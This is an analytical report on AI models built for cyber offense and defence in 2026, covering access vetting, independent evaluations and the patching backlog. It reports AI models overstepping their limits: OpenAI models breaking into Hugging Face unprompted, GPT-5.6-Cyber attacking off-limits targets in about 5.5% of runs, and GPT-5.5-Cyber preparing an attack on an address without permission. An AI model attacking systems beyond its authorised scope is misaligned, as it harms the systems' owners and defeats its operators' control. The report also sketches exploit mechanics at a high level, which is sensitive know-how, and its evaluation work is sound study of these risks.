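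Security companies that had access were more enthusiastic, at least in the comments OpenAI published in May. Manoj Nair of Snyk, which checks software for known flaws, called the partnership "a strategic necessity". Anthony Grieco, Cisco's security chief, said models like GPT-5.5 let his teams investigate incidents faster, but added that "speed cannot be traded for trust". In August Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a firm that stages practice attacks, said the newest cyber model had finished work in under a day that earlier models hadn't resolved in weeks. All three companies were partners or customers, so their praise is weak evidence by itself.

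### What an ID check can't show

An identity check helps OpenAI trace misuse to a named person and can make it harder for a banned user to return. That should deter anyone who fears arrest, but it would do much less to deter a foreign intelligence officer who works at a genuine company as cover. The check also gives little idea of what someone will do once they have access, since criminals have passports and a real security company can employ a dishonest person. OpenAI never claimed that identity was enough, and it also relied on monitoring and on rules about acceptable use.

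Monitoring has trouble distinguishing authorized attacks from unauthorized ones, because an attack on a server looks much the same whether or not the user owns the server. OpenAI began checking identities because of this ambiguity. In OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-5.5-Cyber on a live internet address, the user gave no evidence of permission to attack it, but the model prepared the attack anyway. OpenAI wrote in the same post that wider access would require more confidence about who was using a model, which systems they were targeting and whether they had permission. An ID check addresses only the user's identity.

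Thieves can also take over an account after its owner has passed the check, commonly by phishing, in which a fake login page tricks people into entering their password. From 1 June, OpenAI therefore required individuals with access to its most permissive models to turn on its Advanced Account Security. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems resisted phishing. From 1 September, every individual in the program needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in and won't work on a fake page.

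These rules make it much harder for a stranger to steal an account remotely, but they can't stop the owner from lending it to a friend. Company accounts leave another gap, because OpenAI approves the company, which then decides which employees may use the model. Anthropic had the same problem with Glasswing, but it can happen in many more places in a program for thousands of people.

Identity checks are still a reasonable safeguard for a model that gives attackers modest help, because the few who get through gain little. As models get better at hacking, one bad user can do more damage, so the case for admitting everyone who passes gets weaker. OpenAI moved away from that policy over the rest of the year.

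### From the May preview to Daybreak

OpenAI released a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, with stronger verification than in the rest of the program. It advised most security teams to stay with ordinary GPT-5.5 under Trusted Access, which it thought could handle the vast majority of legitimate defensive work. The full version followed on 22 June, as OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced.

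On the same day, OpenAI began to let approved security companies build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into their products, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A small business can benefit from this without applying to OpenAI, and the security company, rather than OpenAI, deals directly with the customer.

In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers of Daybreak, its wider security program. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders its general-purpose models with the outside filters removed. Daybreak Red gives them the specially trained cyber models for finding new flaws, building exploits and staging attacks. Individuals and organisations can apply for either tier, and must make a legal declaration about how they will use the models. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio called the two tiers "a good first step", according to Infosecurity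 Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

Days earlier, OpenAI had announced it was delaying its next general model, Astra, which had reached Critical hacking ability in safety tests. In April the company had expected versions of its existing safeguards to be enough for its next, more powerful models. It launched Astra in September, so the forecast wasn't badly wrong, but the company had been too confident that the releases would go smoothly.

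### GPT-6 Cyber

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without any human telling them to attack the company. Identity checks can't guard against this risk, because they help only if the model attacks what the user wants it to attack.

*GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI's 5 November announcement of its fourth cyber model, emphasizes obedience as much as skill. The company says it trained the model to find and confirm exploitable flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set". In one test, OpenAI gave the model a difficult assignment among easy targets that it had no permission to touch. GPT-6 Cyber attacked one of them in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51%, or about one run in 18, for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*. When OpenAI added safety instructions, it saw no violations by GPT-6 Cyber. That is a large improvement,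 but OpenAI designed the test, and a real network contains many more off-limits targets.

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates Critical, is also far more dangerous than the model that started the argument in April. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI's researchers used it to build working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, the system that runs many of the world's servers. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown. An attacker would first need an ordinary account on the machine, but could then take complete control of it.

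OpenAI started with a small group of approved customers from Daybreak Red. By default, their software can send requests to the model only from approved networks, so stolen login details alone aren't enough to use it. OpenAI planned to let in all Red customers over the following weeks, and was opening the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to the whole tier. It was also creating a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure, and offering more organisations and individual researchers early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue.

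By November, OpenAI was choosing who got its most dangerous model first, which is what Matin had objected to in April. Anthropic had begun taking applications. Google had taken a similar approach in September, when it gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first. The companies still used different names and forms, but all three now vetted defenders and gave them more access than they gave the public.

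Such a system still works poorly for volunteers who maintain open-source software. The developer Andrew O'Shei wrote the day after the launch that restricting GPT-6 Cyber was practical and would buy time. But he added that large companies can handle the paperwork, while independent maintainers are left "on the receiving end of automated discovery tools" (O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*). OpenAI partly addressed this problem through a separate scheme, which had already given free security scans to more than 1,000 open-source projects by April. Some maintainers of critical projects could also use the scanning tool themselves if OpenAI selected them.

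## The sceptics' case and what independent tests found

This vetting is worthwhile only if the models can do what their makers claim. In April 2026 the public had little evidence besides Anthropic's own claims, and several well-known critics thought the company was exaggerating. Over the next two months, outside evidence came from AISLE, a security startup with a competing system; AISI, the British government's testing institute; and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

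### The charge of hype

The day after the launch, Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, gave these reasons for calm:

1. Anthropic had made the model's job easier than in real life by turning off "sandboxing", the barrier that stops a hijacked program from reaching the rest of the computer.
2. Open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos Preview did, at least under simplified conditions.
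3. Mythos Preview was "incrementally better" than other recent models, and no breakthrough.

The first point probably refers to Anthropic's Firefox test. But Anthropic also described an attack that combined four browser flaws and escaped the sandbox. Marcus accepted that the demonstration was a good reason to improve regulation and security, but he objected to the panic and felt that "we were played".

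Newport reached a similar conclusion from Anthropic's own figures. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a well-known benchmark of cybersecurity problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Newport called the difference "solid incremental progress". In an interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, Schneier said that Anthropic was persuading people of a "step change" that might not have happened. Despite his doubts, he thought it sensible to give the largest software makers access first rather than release the model to everyone.

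The sceptics also had a precedent in GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. OpenAI released the full version later that year, and no disaster followed. When Anthropic put a Mythos-class model on general sale in June 2026, Marcus summed up the pattern as "Scare, hype, release" in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had co-written OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement before they moved to Anthropic.

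Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview doesn't show how capable the model was, because publicity and caution could each explain it. A company can profit from calling its product too dangerous to sell, since journalists write about it and governments ask for meetings. Marcus noted that Anthropic's valuation leapt. But an honest company would also withhold a dangerous model, work on safeguards and release it later. Anthropic said in April that this was its plan, and the model it sold in June, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

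Outsiders could not settle the question in April either. Anthropic described only a few of the flaws it had found, since details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. It also withheld the model from the people most likely to be sceptical. Both decisions were reasonable, but they left readers with a handful of examples Anthropic had picked.

### What AISLE tested

AISLE's chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, used those examples in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the study that became the sceptics' main evidence. Schneier, Marcus and Newport all cited it, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* (2026), which examines their arguments. Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, extracted the function (a short section of a program that does one job) containing each one, and asked small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, to assess it. Each model answered a single request,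 with no tools and no access to the rest of the program.

One of the flaws was a 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD, an operating system that runs many servers. The faulty function copies a user's credentials from the network into a space with about 90 bytes free, without checking whether they fit. An attacker can send up to 400 bytes, and the extra 300 or so overwrite neighbouring memory, which lets the attacker take control of the machine. All eight models spotted the bug, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens.

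The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. OpenBSD numbers the data it sends and compares these numbers to track what has arrived. If two numbers are about two billion apart, the comparison overflows and gives the wrong answer, so a carefully chosen number can pass two checks that contradict each other. Only one of the eight models, OpenAI's free GPT-OSS-120b, explained the whole flaw. Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, called the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios".

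GPT-OSS-120b then failed an easier exercise by calling a harmless piece of Java code critically vulnerable. A smaller model from the same family judged the code correctly. Fort concluded that no model was best at everything, and that most of the value came from the system around the model, which picks the code to examine and checks the answers. This conclusion suits AISLE, which builds such a system, but the uneven results do support the claim that no model was best at everything.

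Fort also asked the models about exploiting the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them which of the system's protections were missing. They described the right general technique. He then asked how to deliver an attack of more than 1,000 bytes when the flaw let an attacker send only about 300 at once. Mythos Preview had solved this by splitting the attack into 15 requests. None of the small models suggested that, though several proposed other ways around the limit. Fort didn't run any of their plans, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

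On 9 April Fort added a test after a reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in code that had been fixed. Fort gave six models the repaired function three times each, and they wrongly called it vulnerable in 12 of the 18 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time on both the flawed and repaired versions. Some of the models may have reported the original flaw mainly because Fort had asked them to look for one.

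### Searching a whole program

Fort acknowledged that his tests gave the models a large head start. The models did not have to search a whole program, run any code or build a working exploit. One commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* (2026), an online discussion of the study, compared this to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack.

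Fort answered that a good scanning system does the narrowing down. It can send every function to a cheap model, and "a thousand adequate detectives" will find more flaws than a single brilliant one. But then false alarms become the main problem. If a program has 10,000 functions and one of them contains a serious flaw, a model that wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones will produce about 500 false alarms, and somebody has to check them all. The repaired FreeBSD function was unusually tricky, so the two-thirds error rate probably wouldn't apply to ordinary code, but even a far lower rate would create a lot of checking work.

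Other research also suggests that finding a flaw unaided is much harder than working on a known one. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes an early experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 real flaws when it had their public descriptions and 7% when it didn't. In a newer test of 920 tasks, also covered in the survey, models patched 82.3% of flaws when that was their only job, but succeeded in only 7.6% of cases when they also had to find and demonstrate the flaw. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that most AI agents got much better at attacking websites once they knew which address on the site was vulnerable.

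AISLE has better evidence for its case than the small-model study. Since mid-2025, its full system had found more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects, including all 12 that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, fixed in one security release. Fort later distinguished his "toy experiments" from this record in the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, and wrote that AISLE "matches and sometimes even surpasses Mythos" at finding zero-days. The record shows that experts could find serious flaws in large programs before Mythos Preview existed, but because they used a range of models, it doesn't show that small ones are enough.

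Opus 4.6, which anyone could already use, also reproduced the showcased OpenBSD flaw in three out of three runs by the security company Vidoc, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

The May scan of curl tested Mythos Preview on code that several AI tools had already checked. In the previous eight to ten months, AISLE's system, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, perhaps a dozen or more of them for confirmed vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and about twenty ordinary bugs. Stenberg thought it might be "a little bit better" than the earlier tools, but not enough to make much difference.

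The count is low partly because curl had already fixed the easier flaws found with earlier tools, so even a much better model would have found fewer. Stenberg acknowledged this, and said that Mythos might do better on other programs. But by late May the curl team had confirmed twelve flaws for the next release, and only one came from the Mythos scan. Researchers may have reported some of the other eleven before the scan, but it still seems unlikely that Mythos Preview found every flaw.

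The scan also didn't test the model's ability to build working attacks, the skill that worried Anthropic most, because Stenberg's team only needed to find the flaws in the code so that they could fix them.

### AISI's tests in April and May

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave the first measurements from a government. Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on the expert-level puzzles, which are the hardest of four levels and include analysing compiled programs and exploiting memory errors.

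Each puzzle tests a few skills in isolation, while a real attacker has to get through many stages in a row. AISI therefore also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of around 20 machines. The model starts inside the network without a password. It has to explore the network, steal login details, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them all.

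Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. These averages fit Marcus's description of incremental progress fairly well, since Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway. The three completed attacks fit it less well, because each gave the model control of the whole network, which no earlier model had managed.

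This network was an easier target than a well-run company's would be. AISI had built weaknesses into it, nobody was watching for intruders, common defensive tools were missing, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but said it couldn't tell how the model would do against strong defences. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, an industrial plant called Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the plant's office computers, so the failure showed little about whether it could attack the machinery.

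At the end of April, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert puzzles and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. The Mythos Preview score was slightly lower than the one AISI had given earlier that month. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones only one time fewer than Mythos Preview. It suggested that Anthropic's extra caution may have been unnecessary, or that the real reason for the slow release was a shortage of computing power. Willison (2026) also considered the two models comparable, and noted that only GPT-5.5 was generally available.

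That seemed to support the sceptics until May, when AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that GPT-5.5 had by then improved to 3 of 10 on The Last Ones.

| Model | Expert puzzles | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
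|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 | not solved |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | not solved |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 68.6% (first given as 73%) | 3 of 10 | not solved |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | no figure | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure the gap precisely, because one of two equally good models could easily finish six times and the other three. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the newer Mythos Preview was ahead, because that model completed an attack that GPT-5.5 never had.

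### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

By June there were enough results for Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) to combine about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of how well models build exploits, into a single score. Epoch then drew a straight line through the scores of leading models since early 2025 and checked how far Mythos Preview was above it.

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, on which a model this good at building exploits would have been due around November 2026. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The two intervals overlap, but Epoch judged Mythos Preview to be much better at exploits, largely because of big improvements on a few of the hardest tests.

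Seven months is a long time in this field. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the length of software tasks models could complete, measured by how long they take people, was doubling about every 4.2 months. AISI found a similar pace for hacking tasks. At that rate, task length would roughly triple in seven months. Epoch's score doesn't measure task length, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the lead, but the lead seems larger than "incremental" suggests.

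Epoch found two reasons why so many people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal. The first was that some testers had used an early copy of Mythos Preview, saved before Anthropic finished training the model. That copy was close to GPT-5.5, but Project Glasswing members received a stronger version on 7 April. People who relied on tests of the early copy therefore underestimated the model that Anthropic was restricting.

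The other reason was that several popular benchmarks had become too easy. When two models both score close to the maximum, the test can't show how much better one of them is. The maximum is often below 100% because some problems are faulty or impossible. ExploitGym, for example, tests whether models can exploit 898 real flaws, but estimates that only 60% to 70% can be exploited in the way the test requires, so Epoch treated 65% as a perfect score.

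The figures Newport quoted have the same problem. They come from CyberGym, which gives a model the description of an old flaw and asks for an input that crashes the program. Epoch estimated that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to use, which would limit scores to about 95%, and suspected the true limit was lower. Mythos scored 83.1%, so it had little room to show further ability. Newport also used the result to judge how well Mythos finds flaws, but CyberGym doesn't measure that, because it tells the model what to look for. Epoch used a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6, however, which helps his case by cutting Mythos's lead from more than 16 points to about 9.

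On finding flaws, Epoch was much closer to the sceptics. It knew of no good public benchmark on which models still had room to improve. Project Glasswing members recorded far more serious flaws after April, but they had also begun spending far more on the search, helped by Anthropic's credits. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Epoch took AISLE's study and the curl scan as signs that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

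Epoch thought the practical advantage of Mythos Preview was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. This is plausible, because a model that can build a working exploit has shown that the flaw is real. Curl's experience only partly supports this explanation. Hardly any of the twenty or so ordinary bugs were false alarms, but four of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities turned out not to be vulnerabilities.

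The review isn't fully independent of the companies, since some of the scores came from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the biggest improvements was on Anthropic's own test, in which Mythos Preview exploited all 405 programs that handle cryptocurrency. But Epoch also used AISI's simulations and public benchmarks, which showed large gains too. Marcus was probably wrong to call the advance incremental, at least on exploits. Stenberg's doubts about finding flaws have held up well.

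### The missing evidence on GPT-5.4-Cyber

Almost all of this testing covered Mythos Preview or OpenAI's general-purpose models. There is no known independent test of GPT-5.4-Cyber, even though OpenAI gave the model to government testers in Britain and the United States. Epoch's review has no score for it. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reproduced AISI's chart in May, but the cyber model named in the caption was GPT-5.5-Cyber, the successor to GPT-5.4-Cyber.

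The ordinary GPT-5.4's results are a rough guide to GPT-5.4-Cyber's abilities, because OpenAI had mainly trained the cyber version to refuse less. GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% of AISI's expert puzzles, well behind Mythos Preview, and never finished The Last Ones. It also missed the OpenBSD flaw in every one of Vidoc's runs. GPT-5.4-Cyber could have done better if refusals had held the ordinary model back, and its extra training in analysing compiled software may have helped too. But there is no public evidence that it came close to Mythos Preview, whereas GPT-5.5 was a much closer match.

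### A harder network in December

The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that its simulations soon became too easy, so it spent five months building a harder one called Zero Energy. Unlike the earlier ones, it had no deliberate way in. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models broke in on every completed run.

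GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the simulation "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

Zero Energy represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate areas for office staff, administrators and researchers. Traffic between its machines is encrypted or signed, and software looks for malicious activity. Each model started on a computer with ordinary hacking tools, and its goal was to get the scrambled copy of the main administrator's password for the research area. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI gave the models only this goal.

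To reach it, the models formed theories about how the network's services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI called this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in earlier simulations. It also differs from what Stenberg saw in the spring, when AI tools were finding new examples of familiar mistakes. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50.

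AISI attached a long list of limits to the result:

- It had switched off the models' safeguards, so members of the public wouldn't get the same help.
- No security staff were watching the network or responding to the attack.
- One of the usual Windows protections was off because it worked badly inside the simulation.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real companies use.
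- A mistake in the setup let the models fake connections from inside the network, and so reach systems that AISI had meant to keep out of range.

The setup mistake matters less for comparing the result with April's, because the model also started inside the network in The Last Ones. Neither test measured how well a model breaks in from outside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) corrects another misreading, that the model did in five hours what took people five months. The five months were spent building the network, and nobody timed human attackers. AISI regarded the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", since more money or a human helper might have improved it.

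None of this proves that the alarm in April was justified. AISI hasn't published a Zero Energy result for Mythos Preview, which might have failed as completely as GPT-5.6 Sol did. But the result does make the word "incremental" less reassuring, because models needed only a few increments to get from a small, badly defended network to a hardened one in less than eight months.

In a separate test, the security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but never succeeded against fully hardened ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 52% on avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy couldn't measure how much that weakness matters, because it had no security team to notice the intruder.

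## Whether early access gets flaws fixed in time

Software with a known flaw stays vulnerable until somebody confirms the report, fixes the code and installs the new version on the machines that run the old one. Glasswing and Trusted Access made defenders much faster at finding flaws, but to benefit from that speed, defenders also had to finish these steps before attackers had similar models.

### How a fix can help attackers

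A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which endangers everyone who hasn't installed it. For example, if the new version of a program rejects names longer than 64 characters, longer names probably did something harmful in the old version, and attackers know to try them on machines that still run it.

AI makes it easier to spot such changes. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that the company's threat researchers said in September that hackers were getting better at using AI to study patches. The researchers thought it "possible" that attackers now found this more efficient than searching for zero-days. They also attributed the year's rise in exploitation to fast attacks on serious flaws rather than to a large number of new zero-days.

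For flaws that attackers exploited, the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the security data company VulnCheck cited in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Attacks can come much sooner when somebody publishes a demonstration exploit. CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks on such flaws began within 48 hours of the demonstration. Keeping a patch secret doesn't solve the problem, because someone else with a good model can still find the flaw.

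### What practitioners said in the spring

By 22 May Anthropic was saying that progress now depended less on finding flaws than on "how quickly we can verify, disclose, and patch" them. Some open-source maintainers had asked the company to send its reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

Companies that had tried the new models described similar problems in Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. Microsoft expected AI to find more flaws and put pressure on defenders to triage and patch faster. Cisco warned that the models' confident, plausible claims were wrong often enough to make unreviewed output "worthless". About 30% of the flaws the models reported at Palo Alto Networks were false alarms, though the rate fell after the company adapted the models to its products. XBOW, a startup that uses AI to test defences, found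 that Mythos was excellent at auditing source code but sometimes overstated how much a flaw mattered in practice.

Lee Klarich, Palo Alto Networks' chief product officer, thought attackers would have an easier time because they are already experts at exploiting software. They also have less work to do, since they can drop a doubtful lead and try another, while a defender who drops one may leave a real flaw open.

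The models also appeared to speed up repairs. Anthropic reported that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster, and that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times the usual number of patches. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explained that these customers were mostly fixing their own code, whereas open-source flaws usually have to wait for a volunteer to fix them.

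The two groups were therefore partly describing different situations. A company can assign more paid programmers to patches, which a volunteer project usually can't do. But Anthropic and its partners supplied most of the evidence for faster repair, and a count of patches doesn't show whether they work.

In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password company 1Password gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six serious and complicated flaws to repair. They used the versions of the models that OpenAI and Anthropic offered to verified defenders. A patch succeeded only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't otherwise change how the program behaved. Few patches met that standard. The models often blocked some ways to exploit a flaw but not others, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause.

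Mierczuk and colleagues concluded that highly automated repair was more likely to break a program, add a flaw or hide one than to fix it. They deliberately picked difficult flaws, so the models would probably do better on ordinary ones, and newer models may do better on both. The results are still a good reason to have an experienced programmer check each patch, which takes time.

### A worked example

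An invented example shows why slow repair matters. Suppose defenders have a 25-week head start, and an AI model gives one group of maintainers 1,000 valid reports over the first ten weeks. The maintainers can fix 25 flaws a week.

After 25 weeks they have fixed 625 flaws, which leaves 375 unfixed. If users take four weeks to install each fix, only the 525 fixes released by week 21 are installed by the end of the head start, so 475 flaws remain exposed.

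| Change to the example | Unfixed after 25 weeks | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 375 | 475 |
| All 1,000 reports arrive in the first week | 375 | 475 |
| Maintainers fix 35 flaws a week | 125 | 265 |
| Users install fixes in one week | 375 | 400 |

A model that finds flaws faster changes neither figure, because maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. Fixing ten more flaws a week cuts the number of unfixed flaws by two thirds. Installing fixes faster also helps, but less in this case.

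The example unrealistically treats every flaw as equally dangerous. Perhaps only 50 of the 1,000 would be useful to an attacker. If the maintainers could recognise those 50, they could fix them in two weeks, and the backlog would matter much less. A model that judges severity well may therefore be more useful than one that finds more flaws. Faster discovery does help a team that has run out of reports to work on, but few volunteer projects were in that position in 2026.

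### What became of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's scans of open-source software provide the most detailed public record of how repair went. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved a high or critical rating.

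Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers by then, and that 75 had patches. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. The company said the patch count was low because many reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers already had too much work. It also said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws that already had patches, which would leave out the slowest ones.

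In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries but found it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and suspected "something fishy about the data". He objected most to Anthropic's refusal to release the details. The company had just opened a public dashboard, though much of the data on it was totals.

The dashboard covers flaws of every severity. On 22 May it showed 1,596 reports to 281 projects, according to Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Maintainers had fixed 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, give later figures.

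| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Late August | 26,153 | about 2,300 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

Going by these totals, maintainers patched roughly 24 flaws a week between May and August and roughly 21 a week between August and November, even though Anthropic went from sending them about 50 reports a week to almost 300. The weekly rates are approximate because Anthropic updates its figures in batches, and patches for the autumn reports may still follow.

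### The dispute over 217 fixes

Critics quoted a much lower number of fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217, using the ledger in which Anthropic tracks individual flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down the ledger's 7,349 entries:

- Maintainers had received 4,866 reports that the ledger did not mark as fixed.
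- Another 217 entries were marked as fixed.
- Anthropic had yet to report 193.
- The other entries were 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

Cornelißen explains that the dashboard's total was almost three times as high because it counts every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, even if they never replied to Anthropic. The 217 are only the entries that the ledger lists as fixed. The higher number is probably more accurate, because VulnCheck had itself traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, and open-source projects usually publish such an entry along with the fix.

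VulnCheck also compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which makes the project look like an almost total failure. But most of those findings were a model's unchecked guesses, which maintainers had never had the chance to fix. Maintainers had issued patches for about 12% of the 5,087 reports they received, which is a fairer measure but still a low share after seven months.

Anthropic reported that 94.2% of findings were valid, but this figure covers only the 6,376 that outside reviewers had checked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) points out that the valid findings include duplicates and flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix. The high percentage means that the model was usually right, but it doesn't measure how many flaws were fixed.

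The model was less reliable at judging how serious a flaw was. Garrity found that, among flaws with both ratings available in September, Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers had given those ratings to only 51.3%. When nearly every flaw is labeled urgent, maintainers have to work out for themselves which to fix first.

### Shorter deadlines and unchecked reports

Triage was holding up Anthropic too. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The new service, OSS Scanner, sends results to projects that ask for them, without waiting for human review. Some projects may prefer to see everything at once, but volunteers, rather than Anthropic's reviewers, then have to check the results.

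Cornelißen's own company also uses AI to search open-source software, but it works more slowly, checking each finding and attaching evidence that maintainers can reproduce. Cornelißen reports that maintainers had fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The sample is small and the figures come from the company itself, so they are only weak evidence that fewer, better reports get more flaws fixed.

Some maintainers changed how they work. One example is curl, where the Mythos scan had found just one minor vulnerability. Since 26 October, the project has taken reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more people can help with them. According to Cornelißen, over 90% of the reports it received in recent years were below high severity. Attackers can also read the public reports, but its maintainers decided that the risk was acceptable for minor flaws.

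Delay is also risky, because somebody else may find the same flaw. Garrity counted 18 flaws that already had patches before Anthropic reported them. The 1,654 duplicates in November's ledger may be further evidence of this, although Anthropic's models could have found some of those flaws twice. If other researchers keep finding these flaws, attackers with similar tools can probably find them too.

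Anthropic gave this as a reason to shorten the time it keeps a flaw secret. From January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives maintainers 30 days to fix high and critical flaws and 45 days to fix others, down from 90. The company will also wait 30 days after a patch, rather than 45, before publishing full technical details. It will agree on other timetables for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems.

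In June, 168 findings were about to reach the old 90-day deadline for publication, and VulnCheck called this a "real test." In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws had passed the deadline without being published, and gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

A shorter deadline makes sense if flaws no longer stay secret for 90 days, and it may persuade a slow company to hire more people. Volunteers have less room to respond. In the worked example, the maintainers could fix at most 25 flaws a week even with a deadline, so many flaws would be published without a fix. Users would at least learn to switch off a risky feature, but attackers would learn about the flaw on the same day. Anthropic promised to send proposed patches where possible and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large number of reports.

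### Companies that fix their own software

The ledger leaves out the flaws that Glasswing's partners found in their own products. Anthropic said in May that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It did not say how many the partners had fixed, but several of them described their own results.

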